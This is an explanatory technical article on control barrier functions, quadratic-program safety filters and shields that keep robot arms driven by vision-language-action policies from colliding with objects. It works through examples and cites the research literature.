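# Control barrier functions and safety shields for robots driven by vision-language-action models

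## Where a safety filter sits between a learned policy and the motors

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned model that maps camera images and a language instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", to motion commands for a robot. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. The resulting policy has no component that computes the distance between the gripper and a glass, or that blocks a command that would close that distance too fast.

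A safety filter is a separate component that checks each command from the policy and changes or replaces it if it would take the robot out of a set of states defined as safe. The idea comes from control theory and is older than VLA policies. The most common tool there is the control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that is at least zero in every safe state. The robot always has an available command that limits how fast the function decreases, so that it never falls below zero. A shield, in the strict sense, is a safety filter that permits an action only if it has verified that the robot can continue safely afterward.

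### What comes out of the policy

Most manipulation policies command the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) and leave the individual joints to other software. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training VLA policies to avoid collisions, each command has seven numbers: three for a change of position, three for a change of orientation and one for the gripper. Other policies output velocities. The interface of *Rho* (2026) takes vectors of up to 32 numbers, which can represent joint angles or end-effector poses, relative or absolute, for one or more arms. Anyone adding a filter has to know what the numbers represent, because a displacement and a target position need different arithmetic before the filter can check distances.

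Recent policies also output commands in action chunks, short sequences that the policy produces in one call and the robot executes before the next call. SafeDojo's chunks hold 8 commands, and *ScaleVLA* (2026), a policy with 552 billion parameters, predicts 16 at once on a standard set of simulated tasks. ScaleVLA generates each chunk by refining random noise in four steps into commands that resemble the demonstrations, and this procedure has no natural place for a safety check.

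Chunks make the motion smoother, but they also make the robot act on old information. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), robots typically execute a chunk open-loop (without new observations) or average overlapping chunks. A copy of the openpi control code for Franka arms that s3y uploaded to Hugging Face runs eight commands from each chunk by default, or half a second of motion. If somebody puts a glass down during that half second, the remaining commands will not reflect it.

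### One command on its way to the motors

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, ran two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm. The policies ran at 15 Hz and the low-level controller at 1 kHz, so the controller completed about 67 cycles per policy step. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, used the same arm and rates for AEGIS, which they present as the first system to apply a CBF filter to a VLA policy.

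The two rates exist because the two layers do different jobs. A large network is slow and its targets jump from one to the next, while motors need a fresh torque value every millisecond or so. San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, describe a controller that bridges this gap, and Huang and colleagues collected their demonstrations with it. In one of its modes it acts as if a spring joined the gripper to the latest target pose:

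$$\tau = J^\top (K_p\, e - K_d\, J \dot q)$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the target pose and the current one, $\dot q$ holds the joint velocities, and the matrix $J$ converts joint velocities into gripper velocity. $K_p$ sets how stiff the spring is and $K_d$ how strongly it damps motion. The result $\tau$ is a torque for each joint, and the controller adds terms to it for effects such as gravity and friction. The controller pulls the gripper toward the target even when an obstacle is in the way.

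Now take a single command. The policy receives images from a wrist camera and a third-person camera, the joint states and the instruction to put the sponge into the basket, and it outputs a small displacement toward the basket. That output, before any correction, is the nominal command. An obstacle stands on the direct path. Before the command reaches the controller, it passes through the filter, which needs four things:

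- The robot's state. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists joint positions, velocities and torques among the measurements that the arm sends 1,000 times a second, and the accompanying software library computes from them where the gripper is.
- A model of how the robot moves in response to a command. This can be very crude. For simulations in which the policy controls only position, Hu and colleagues use $\dot p = 0.2u$: the gripper's velocity is 0.2 times the command $u$. The model leaves out mass, motors and delay.
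- A description of the hazard. Huang and colleagues run an object detector on the colour image, use a depth camera to turn the detected region into a cloud of points in space, and approximate that cloud by an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid stands in for the end effector.
- The nominal command, since the filter has to measure how far each possible correction departs from it.

If the nominal command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it solves a small optimization problem to find the closest safe command. In Hu and colleagues' system, this takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 2% of the time the policy needs. The filter also checks each command in a chunk separately and can use new joint readings each time, whereas the policy does not use new readings between calls.

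The controller then turns the corrected command into torques, and the arm moves almost as commanded. San José Pro and colleagues suddenly moved the target of a real Franka arm and found that the gripper settled 0.8 to 5.5 mm from the new target, depending on the controller's settings. A compliant controller also lets the arm give way when something pushes on it, which is the reason for using one. A filter above the controller corrects the command but doesn't directly control the resulting motion, so its safety margin has to cover the difference between the commanded and actual motion.

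The arm has built-in protection. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets maximum values for position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a command that exceeds one of them aborts the motion. These limits don't take into account the objects around the arm. The gripper may travel at up to 1.7 metres per second, so it could sweep through a row of glasses at 1 metre per second without exceeding any of them.

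### A dish beside a glass

Suppose the robot has to fetch a dish, and a glass stands just to the left of the gripper's path. We require the gripper to stay at least 3 cm from the glass, so the glass and the 3 cm around it form a keep-out region. Let $h$ be the gripper's distance to the glass minus 3 cm. The safe set is every state with $h \ge 0$, where the gripper is outside the keep-out region.

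A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Being in the set now is not enough to guarantee this. If the safe set ends 3 cm from a glass, a gripper 4 cm from the glass and moving toward it at half a metre per second is still in the set but will leave it in 20 milliseconds. A policy running at 15 Hz may not issue another command for up to 67 milliseconds. A filter that waited until the gripper reached the edge would act too late, so it has to limit the speed of approach earlier, allowing fast motion far from the edge and only slow motion close to it. The barrier condition is the formula for this limit.

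The correction should also be as small as possible. If the gripper is at the edge of the keep-out region and the nominal command is 2 cm forward and 1 cm left, toward the glass, the filter removes the centimetre to the left and keeps the 2 cm forward. The filter has no representation of the dish the policy is steering toward, so a smaller change preserves more of the policy's skill. For the same reason, the filter can't plan a route to the dish. If the glass stood directly in front of the dish, the closest safe command might be to hardly move, and the policy would have to steer around the glass from there.

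### Why not train the policy to be safe?

An alternative is to train the policy itself to be cautious. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a mobile robot that finds and fetches objects in simulated homes. Unsafe events, such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile things or touching a hot stove, add to a running total. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) maximizes task reward while keeping the expected total below a limit. Compared with the best earlier method, the total fell by 83.58% and task success rose by 3.85%.

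On the fetching tasks, the average cost per episode fell from 43.4 to 8.1, which is a large improvement, but violations remain. The cap applies to the average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally have a bad collision.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) targets this weakness by training a second network to estimate whether any safe continuation exists from the current view. When the network estimates that none exists, training ignores the task reward and pushes the policy toward recovery. Despite the method's name, the finished policy runs without a shield. On a simulated reaching task with a Franka arm, the safety cost was 45.0 without safety training, 13.4 with SafeVLA's method and 3.5 with ShieldVLA. Across five environments, Tayal and Nambi report a safety cost 57% below SafeVLA's on average, though still above zero.

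Safe behaviour that a policy has learned can also fail to carry over to new conditions. When Tayal and Nambi changed both the colours and the lighting in a simulated navigation task, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7, although ShieldVLA's cost fell on another navigation task. Huang and colleagues object more generally that such training gives no hard constraint outside the scenarios the robot trained on. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that learning from mistakes on a physical robot takes time and that an unsafe trial can break something.

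A filter avoids most of this. It works without retraining the policy, and it can accept a constraint that nobody had thought of before the robot was switched on. In AEGIS, a vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and the system builds the constraint around that object. An operator could also define a constraint by drawing a box around an object, such as a laptop.

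Training a policy to avoid obstacles still has advantages over filtering its commands. A trained policy needs no extra computation at run time. It also needs no depth camera, calibration or geometric model of the obstacle, which SafeDojo describes as impractical requirements in open-ended settings. It can also learn avoidance that fits the task, such as a path around the glass that still ends at the dish, whereas a filter can only deflect commands one at a time.

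SafeDojo's results are the strongest evidence for this view. SafeDojo trains the policy inside a learned video simulator, which avoids damage to real objects, and tests it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu and colleagues built by adding obstacles to existing tasks. It measures safe success, which means the robot completes the task without any collisions. With obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo reached 53.25%, SafeVLA's method reached 45%, and the starting policy without a filter reached 39%. Adding the AEGIS filter to the starting policy lowered its safe success to 28.5%.

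With the filter, the share of tasks completed dropped from 52% to 32%, but about 88% of those completed tasks were free of collisions, against 75% without it and 83% for SafeDojo. The filter seems to have prevented collisions but also kept the robot from finishing some tasks. It is unclear how far this generalizes. SafeDojo's team ran every method itself, on a policy called OpenVLA-OFT. Hu and colleagues, using π0.5 as the policy, found that their filter raised task success on the same benchmark from 50.9% to 68.1% when the policy controlled only position, because obstacles that stayed upright did not end up in the robot's way. SafeDojo's predicted safety cost stayed within the budget during training, but its team states that this does not establish that the constraint holds in deployment.

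### What a certificate covers

Safety filters can come with a mathematical proof of safety, which training lacks. In papers on filters, "certified" or "guaranteed" safety means that such a proof exists. The proof applies to a model of the robot and the scene, so it holds for the real robot only as far as the model's assumptions do.

Hu and colleagues' theorem is a useful example because most of its assumptions are explicit. It assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle, cleaned up the point cloud correctly and has a complete picture of the obstacle, so that one ellipsoid fully encloses the obstacle and another fully encloses the end effector. It also assumes that the two ellipsoids start apart. Under these assumptions, the filter keeps $h$, which here measures the separation between the ellipsoids, from falling below zero. The ellipsoids therefore never overlap, so the end effector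 never hits the obstacle.

In simulations by Hu and colleagues, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% when the policy controlled only position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it also controlled rotation. The remaining collisions do not contradict the theorem behind the filter's safety guarantee. Hu and colleagues trace them mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong object, placed it wrongly, or discarded so many points that the ellipsoid came out too small. Sometimes another part of the arm hit something, and the theorem covers only the end effector. The filter computes $h$ as a distance between two ellipsoids, so $h$ can stay positive while the gripper is touching the glass.

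Once the gripper holds the dish, the dish sticks out beyond it, so the rim can knock the glass over while the gripper stays 3 cm away. The proof remains true because it covers only the shape that represents the gripper. Somebody has to enlarge that shape to include the dish, and no theorem about the old shape will show that this is necessary.

For these reasons, a proof and a collision rate are different kinds of evidence, and a reader of this literature needs both. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) classify the field's safety claims this way, keeping formal guarantees separate from statistical and empirical evidence. They find that formal support is weak for long, contact-heavy tasks, which include much of what people want a robot arm to do.

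## Computing the smallest safe correction

A control barrier function uses a single inequality to limit how fast the robot may approach a hazard, given the remaining distance. The inequality is linear in the command, so finding the safe command closest to the original takes little computation. With one hazard, the formula is short enough to work out by hand.

### The barrier condition

Let $x$ be the robot's state and $h(x)$ a smooth function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

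$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice multiplies $h$ by a positive constant, the barrier gain, also written $\alpha$. If $h$ is a distance in metres, the gain has the unit "per second", and $\alpha h$ is the greatest speed at which the robot may approach the hazard. With a gain of 2 per second, that speed is 0.10 m/s at 5 cm from the edge, 0.02 m/s at 1 cm and zero at the edge. The function $h$ is a CBF if, in every state, at least one command available to the robot satisfies the condition.

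The proof that $h$ never falls below zero rests on a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in the 1940s. A state that changes continuously can leave the set where $h \ge 0$ only by crossing its edge, so if $h is not decreasing at any point of the edge, the set is forward invariant. The theorem also needs the slope of $h$ to be nonzero along the edge, so that "outward" has a definite direction. At the edge $h = 0$, so $\alpha(h) = 0$ and the barrier condition becomes $dh/dt \ge 0$, which is what Nagumo's theorem requires. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) prove invariance this way in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

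For a constant gain there is an even more direct argument. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\alpha t}\right) = \left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right)e^{\alpha t} \ge 0$$

The product $h(t)\,e^{\alpha t}$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. This means $h$ decays no faster than an exponential, which never reaches zero. With a gain of $\alpha = 2$ per second, a gripper that starts 5 cm from the edge is still at least 6.8 mm away after one second.

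The condition is also useful after the robot has left the safe set. If a measurement error leaves the gripper 1 cm inside the keep-out region, $h$ is $-0.01$ m and the right-hand side of the inequality becomes 0.02 m/s, so the gripper must retreat at least that fast. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, stress this property because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set.

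The method grew out of barrier certificates, introduced in the 2000s to prove that a system with a fixed controller never reaches an unsafe state. In the notation used here, a certificate required $dh/dt \ge 0$, and the first versions with a control input kept that requirement. Under it, a robot arm could never move its gripper closer to a glass than it already was, so it would be unable to pick up the dish beside the glass. Ames, Xu and colleagues relaxed the requirement to let $h$ decrease inside the safe set, with the allowed rate of decrease shrinking to zero at the edge. One of their test cases was adaptive cruise control, where a car has to be able to get closer to the car ahead. The relaxed condition need not exclude any controller that keeps a closed and bounded safe set forward invariant, because some choice of $\alpha$ makes the condition hold throughout that set.

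### The closest safe command

To turn the condition into a filter, a designer needs a model of how commands change the state. The standard form is

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes what the robot does when the command is zero, and $g$ describes the effect of the command. In the position-only model that Hu and colleagues use, $f$ is zero and $g$ is 0.2. By the chain rule, the rate of change of $h$ is $\nabla h \cdot f + \nabla h \cdot g\,u$, where $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. Write $a$ for the vector that multiplies $u$ in this expression, and $b$ for everything that doesn't involve $u$, which is $\nabla h \cdot f + \alpha(h)$. The barrier condition is then $a \cdot u + b \ge 0$, and the filter solves

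$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \cdot u + b \ge 0$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal command. This is the CBF-QP, a quadratic program because the cost is quadratic and the constraint linear. Huang and colleagues place the same program beneath their VLA policies.

With one constraint no solver is necessary. The permitted commands fill one side of a plane in the space of commands, and $a$ is perpendicular to that plane. If the nominal command lies on the permitted side, it is its own closest safe command. If not, the closest safe command is the foot of the perpendicular from the nominal command to the plane, so it has the form $u_{\text{nom}} + \lambda a$ for some number $\lambda$. Substituting this into $a \cdot u + b = 0$ gives $\lambda$, and both cases fit into one formula:

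$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \max\left(0,\; -\frac{a \cdot u_{\text{nom}} + b}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\right) a$$

The correction points along $a$ and leaves every component perpendicular to $a$ unchanged, so in the example of the dish beside the glass, the filter removed only the motion toward the glass. The AEGIS filter of Hu and colleagues has a single linear constraint, which helps explain why it runs in a fraction of a millisecond.

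Which safe command is closest depends on the units used. When AEGIS controls rotation as well as position, its objective function weights one unit of rotation the same as one unit of translation. Turning the hand can also increase the distance between the two ellipsoids, so the smallest correction may include an unintended twist. A designer can change the weights to penalize rotation more. The seventh number, which opens and closes the gripper, doesn't appear in $h$, so a distance constraint never changes it, and the filter would pass a command to drop a dish onto the glass.

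### A hand 5 cm from the edge

Suppose the hand is 0.15 m from the centre of a hazard and the keep-out radius is 0.10 m, so $h = 0.05$ m. The policy's nominal command is 0.30 m/s toward the hazard and 0.10 m/s sideways. Commands are velocities, so $f$ is zero, and $a$ is the unit vector from the hazard to the hand. The nominal command gives $dh/dt = -0.30$ m/s, because the sideways part doesn't change the distance at that instant.

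With a gain of 2 per second, $h$ may fall no faster than 0.10 m/s. The nominal command exceeds this limit by 0.20 m/s, so the filter adds 0.20 m/s outward. The corrected command is 0.10 m/s inward and still 0.10 m/s sideways. The hand now moves at 45 degrees to the line toward the hazard, instead of about 18 degrees under the nominal command.

With a gain of 10, the limit is 0.50 m/s, so the filter does not yet change the command. It starts to slow the hand when $h$ drops to 3 cm, where the limit equals the 0.30 m/s that the policy commands. With a gain of 2, it starts 15 cm from the edge. A low gain therefore makes the filter intervene early and over a large region, while a high gain delays the correction until the hand is close to the edge and then brakes hard. In a cluttered scene, a gain of 2 could make the filter alter most of the commands near the objects the robot has to handle.

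A high gain seems useful for manipulation because the gripper usually has to work close to objects, but the rate at which the filter runs limits how high the gain can be.

### Sampling error

The proof of invariance assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a digital filter checks it only at intervals and holds the command constant in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that satisfying the condition only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety.

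The head-on case shows why. Let the filter run at 20 Hz, so each step lasts 0.05 s, and let the policy press straight toward the hazard at least as fast as the filter allows. The filter then permits exactly $\alpha h$, and during one step $h$ shrinks by $\alpha h \times 0.05$:

$$h_{\text{next}} = (1 - 0.05\,\alpha)\,h$$

A gain of 20 makes the factor zero, so the hand lands exactly on the edge. Any higher gain makes the factor negative, so the hand crosses the edge.

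| Barrier gain (per second) | Inward speed allowed at h = 5 cm | Distance from the edge at which a 0.30 m/s approach starts to slow | Factor on h per step at 20 Hz, head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 m/s | 15 cm | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.50 m/s | 3 cm | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 m/s | 1.5 cm | 0 |
| 30 | 1.50 m/s | 1 cm | −0.5 |

A hand heading straight for the hazard at 0.30 m/s from 5 cm away covers 15 mm per step, so $h$ falls from 50 mm to 35, 20 and 5 mm. With a gain of 30, the limit is above 0.30 m/s at the first three readings, so the filter makes no correction. At 5 mm the limit is 0.15 m/s. The filter slows the hand to that speed, but the next step is still 7.5 mm long and ends 2.5 mm inside the keep-out region. The next correction moves the hand to 1.25 mm outside the region, then the hand goes back in by about 0.6 mm, and it continues to jitter across the edge in shrinking steps. With a gain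 above 40, the jitter no longer dies out.

Hu and colleagues chose a gain of 10 at 20 Hz, half the critical value. Their physical robot's policy runs at 15 Hz. If the filter ran only that often, the critical gain would be 15, and a gain of 10 would leave a smaller margin. A filter that used one position reading for a whole half-second action chunk would need a gain of 2 or less. This is a good reason to run the filter on every command with fresh joint readings, and faster than the policy if possible.

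For a velocity-controlled hand and a stationary round hazard, keeping the gain at or below one over the step length is enough, provided that the hand really moves as commanded. Motion in a straight line past a round object never approaches it faster than it did at the start of the step. Other motions can. If the commands are joint velocities, for instance, the hand swings through an arc that may bend toward the hazard during the step. Breeden and colleagues handle the general case with an added margin. Written so that positive $h$ is safe, one of their conditions is

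$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h + \frac{1}{2}T\eta$$

where $T$ is the step length, $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and $\eta$ bounds how quickly $dh/dt$ can fall during a step. The ratio $\gamma/T$ takes the place of the gain, so the same ceiling of 20 per second at 20 Hz appears here too.

The margin keeps the robot out of part of the safe set, so too large a margin can make narrow passages unusable. In a simulated vehicle with steps of 0.1 s, the condition above closed off a strip up to 0.013 units wide along the edge, while the best alternative closed off 0.53 units. Only the vehicle with the smaller margin got through a corridor 0.3 units wide. With steps ten times shorter, the strip shrank a hundredfold under this condition but only tenfold under the alternative. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead uses the model to predict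 $h$ at the next sample, tests that value directly and adds a margin for the time between samples.

### Commands that act on acceleration

So far we have assumed that the hand reaches any commanded velocity at once. Under torque control, the command instead sets the acceleration of the joints, so velocity changes gradually. If $h$ is a distance, $dh/dt$ then depends on the current velocity but not on the command. The vector $a$ is therefore zero, and as Ames, Xu and colleagues note, the barrier condition admits either every command or none.

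The usual remedy is to apply the idea twice. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) gives the construction in its plain form. Define a second function

$$h_2 = \frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha_1 h$$

and note that $h_2 \ge 0$ is just the original barrier condition. Then require $dh_2/dt \ge -\alpha_2 h_2$. Differentiating $dh/dt$ brings in the acceleration, so the command appears and the filter has something to adjust. Written out, the requirement is

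$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1 \alpha_2\, h \ge 0$$

with dots for time derivatives. Control engineers call the result a higher-order barrier, or an exponential barrier when both gains are constants. For systems with a longer chain between the command and $h$, they repeat the step until the command shows up.

If the hand is again 5 cm from the edge and moving inward at 0.30 m/s, and both gains are 10, the inequality requires an outward acceleration of at least 1 m/s². The acceleration filter therefore has to brake in this state, where the velocity filter with a gain of 10 made no correction. If the policy keeps commanding inward motion, the required braking rises to about 1.2 m/s² over the next 0.05 s and then falls as the hand slows, and $h$ approaches zero without crossing it.

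With $\alpha_1 = 2$, the calculation fails at the start because $h_2 = -0.30 + 2 \times 0.05 = -0.20$. The hand is inside the original safe set but outside the set where the proof applies. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show that a higher-order barrier keeps the state in the intersection of the sets $h \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$, provided it starts there. In the 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the first gain, which must be at least the approach speed divided by $h$, or 6 per second here. A gain tuned on a slow robot therefore has to be revisited when the robot gets faster.

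AEGIS avoids this construction by treating the hand's velocity as the command and leaving the torques to the low-level controller. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but the safety margin has to cover the controller's delay. For an arm that moves at 0.30 m/s and needs a tenth of a second to slow down, the delay can add as much as 3 cm to the margin.

### When no command satisfies every condition

Each hazard adds a linear inequality, and the filter must find one command that satisfies all of them. The algebra gets longer with more hazards but stays manageable. Formulas for one or two constraints were already known, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends them to any number of constraints, provided a solution exists.

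Another approach is to merge the constraints first. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) blends several barrier functions into one smooth function whose safe set lies inside all the original ones, then applies the formula for a single constraint. The blended set excludes some safe states near the places where the original sets meet. The existence of a solution also depends on the assumption that the blended function is itself a valid CBF.

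*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) studies when several conditions have a common solution. When a hand is between two glasses, with $h_1$ for the left one and $h_2$ for the right one, it may move left at up to $\alpha h_1$ and right at up to $\alpha h_2$. Standing still satisfies both conditions as long as neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ is negative. The same is true for velocity commands and any number of stationary hazards, so such a filter always has a solution inside the safe set.

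The constraints can conflict when one value is already below zero. Suppose a new camera image shifts the estimated position of the left glass, so that $h_1$ becomes $-1$ cm while $h_2$ is 4 mm. With a gain of 2, the hand must move right at 2 cm/s or more to get away from the left glass, but the other glass limits that speed to 0.8 cm/s. No command satisfies both constraints. The general test is that whenever positive weights make the constraint directions cancel, the constant terms multiplied by the same weights must add up to at least zero. In the example, equal weights cancel left and right, but the const
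terms add up to $-1.2$ cm/s, so the test fails.

Motor limits cause a different kind of failure, which can occur with a single hazard when the commands are accelerations. A hand that approaches at 0.30 m/s from 5 cm away needs an average braking of 0.9 m/s² to stop in time. If the motors can deliver only 0.5 m/s², the hand will cross the edge whatever the filter does. The distance to the hazard, though measured correctly, is not a CBF for this robot because the definition requires an *available* command. With those motors, the hand can stop within 5 cm only if it approaches at 0.22 m/s or less.

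Ames, Xu and colleagues described how to design barriers for limited inputs and a higher-order constraint as an open question. The 2019 overview partly answers it by shrinking the safe set. The designer picks an evading manoeuvre, such as full braking, and replaces $h$ with the lowest value it would reach during that manoeuvre. A robot approaching fast then counts as unsafe while it still has room to stop. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives a condition under which the filter always has a solution when the system starts from any state in the safe set.

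An arm with several higher-order constraints and limited motors has both problems, and checking each constraint separately is not enough. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) compute at each step how far the constraints as a group are from having no common solution. They predict this margin one step ahead and use it to choose the task command, so that the system can avoid states where no common solution exists.

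When no solution exists, the solver returns an error instead of a command, and the proof of safety no longer applies. The robot therefore needs a fallback chosen in advance. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which keeps the hand of a VLA-driven robot clear of several obstacles at once, makes an emergency stop.

### The head-on stall

A filter can also fail the task even when every step has a solution. If the policy commands 0.30 m/s straight at the hazard, the correction can only slow the hand, because it acts along the line between the hand and the hazard. With a gain of 2, a hand that starts 5 cm from the edge of the keep-out region is 6.8 mm away after one second and 0.9 mm away after two, when it is moving at less than 2 mm/s. It comes to rest at the edge and stays there for as long as the policy repeats the command. In *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, Xue and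 Figueroa (2025) prove that a velocity-controlled robot's filtered velocity goes to zero at the edge if the command keeps pointing directly at a stationary obstacle.

With a round obstacle and a policy that always heads straight for a goal behind it, an exact head-on approach is mostly a coincidence that a little noise would break. If the hand is slightly off centre, the remaining sideways motion carries it farther from the centre line, and it slides around the obstacle.

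Other policies get stuck much more easily. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, put the attraction to the goal into the quadratic program as a soft constraint, alongside the hard barrier condition. They simulated a point robot that takes velocity commands, with a single circular obstacle. The cost function that drew the robot to its goal was six times as steep sideways as along the line through the obstacle. The robot stopped on the far side of the circle from the goal, even when it started well off to the side. The stopping point was stable, so a robot nudged away from it came back. In their analysis, this happens when the goal cost curves more sharply than the edge of the obstacle.

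Something similar could happen to a policy trained by imitation. If all the demonstrations follow one path to the dish and the policy has learned to return to that path after a disturbance, it will steer back toward the centre line each time the filter lets it drift. The geometry is the same as in the case Reis and colleagues studied, though they did not test learned policies.

The obstacle's shape also matters. The hand can slide along the surface of a hollow obstacle, such as the inside of a C-shaped object, and still get trapped in the hollow. Xue and Figueroa also describe robots that keep moving but circle or oscillate near the edge without getting away from the obstacle.

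*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same limit in filters for VLA policies, where even a long sequence of closest safe commands doesn't form a route around the obstacle. A stall is also hard to detect from the filter's own signals, because the quadratic program has a solution at every step, $h$ stays positive and nothing triggers an emergency stop. To detect a stall, an operator has to measure task progress separately.

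## Choosing between a one-step barrier, lookahead and a verified fallback

The barrier condition tests one command against the current value of $h$. This is enough only if $h$ already accounts for what can happen next, which a plain distance often doesn't. Other filters account for the future explicitly, either by computing in advance which states the robot must never enter or by checking during operation that it still has a safe fallback.

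### A step into a dead end

Suppose a mobile robot is fetching a dish from the closed end of a narrow passage. The cells of the passage are numbered outward from the dish, which is in cell 1. The robot is in cell 3, and a side bay opens off that cell. A person who can't see the robot is pushing a trolley toward it and has reached cell 5. In each time step, the robot moves one cell or stays, and then the trolley moves one cell toward the closed end or stays. The trolley doesn't fit into the bay, so the robot would be safe there. The policy commands a step to cell 2.

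The step causes no immediate harm. If the trolley advances too, it is in cell 4 and the robot is in cell 2, so they are still two cells apart. But the robot no longer has a guaranteed escape. If it returns to cell 3, the trolley can move there as well, and if it stays in the closed end, the trolley can reach it within three more steps.

A barrier based on the distance between robot and trolley permits the step at any gain, because the distance hasn't decreased. The fault lies in the choice of function. A robot in cell $r$ (3 or lower) needs $3 - r$ steps to get back to cell 3, and a trolley in cell $t$ needs $t - 3$. The robot has to get there at least one step earlier, which gives

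$$h = (t - 3) - (3 - r) - 1 = t + r - 7$$

At the start, $h$ is 1. If the robot steps to cell 2 and the trolley advances, $h$ falls to $-1$, so a filter that requires $h \ge 0$ after the trolley's move blocks the step. Staying in cell 3 gives $h = 0$, which is acceptable as long as the robot then enters the bay.

With this $h$, a one-step check is sufficient. But to define $h$, someone had to notice that the robot and the trolley were racing to cell 3, and in a more complicated layout software has to work this out.

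### Discrete shields and reachability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a general procedure for building a shield. The designer supplies a finite model of how the surroundings can respond to each action, and a safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Software combines the two into a game between the robot and its surroundings and finds every state from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits an action only if every response in the model leads to another such state.

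The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that solves the game by working backward. It starts with the set of states that violate the rule, then repeatedly adds any state in which every robot action has some response that leads into the set, until there are no more to add. In the passage, the first round adds the state with the robot in cell 1 and the trolley in cell 2. Later rounds add five more states, including the one with the robot in cell 2 and the trolley in cell 4. The shield blocks the commanded step because it can lead to that state.

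One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states.

If the policy ranks its actions, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Without a ranking, a basic shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action, whereas a CBF-QP looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.

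The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, and models of robot arms are very large. Dividing each of seven joint angles into 20 values gives 1.28 billion states, and adding 20 speeds per joint gives more than $10^{18}$. According to the review, current methods can handle billions of states. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, so a shield is more practical for deciding whether to enter a passage than for controlling seven joints.

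Reachability analysis does the same backward calculation for continuous motion. It finds every state from which the robot can no longer avoid a violation. The result can be a function that is negative in exactly those states, and a filter can use this function as $h$. Standard numerical methods store the function on a grid, so they have the same problem with seven joints. Neural networks can approximate it, even from images, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

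Worst-case models can also make a shield too cautious, because they treat a rare event like a common one. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the robot can then keep the chance of a violation within a set number of steps below a threshold. In the review's simulated drone deliveries, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. A threshold of zero led to a long detour around a building, while thresholds of 3% and 5% allowed a route between buildings and earned more reward. The shield applies the threshold separately at each step, so if a drone keeps taking the permitted risk, its total risk over a flight can exceed the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) points out that every action is risky in some states, and argues for comparing the actions with each other in those states instead of using a fixed threshold.

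### Checking for a way out at run time

For each command, a predictive filter simulates the robot carrying it out and then looks for a continuation that stays in the safe set and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain. This avoids computing the whole set of safe states. If the filter finds a continuation, it passes the command and stores the continuation. Otherwise, the robot follows the one stored at the previous step. A robot that starts with a verified continuation therefore always has one, if the simulation model is right. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) lists such simulation among the usual ways to build a shield.

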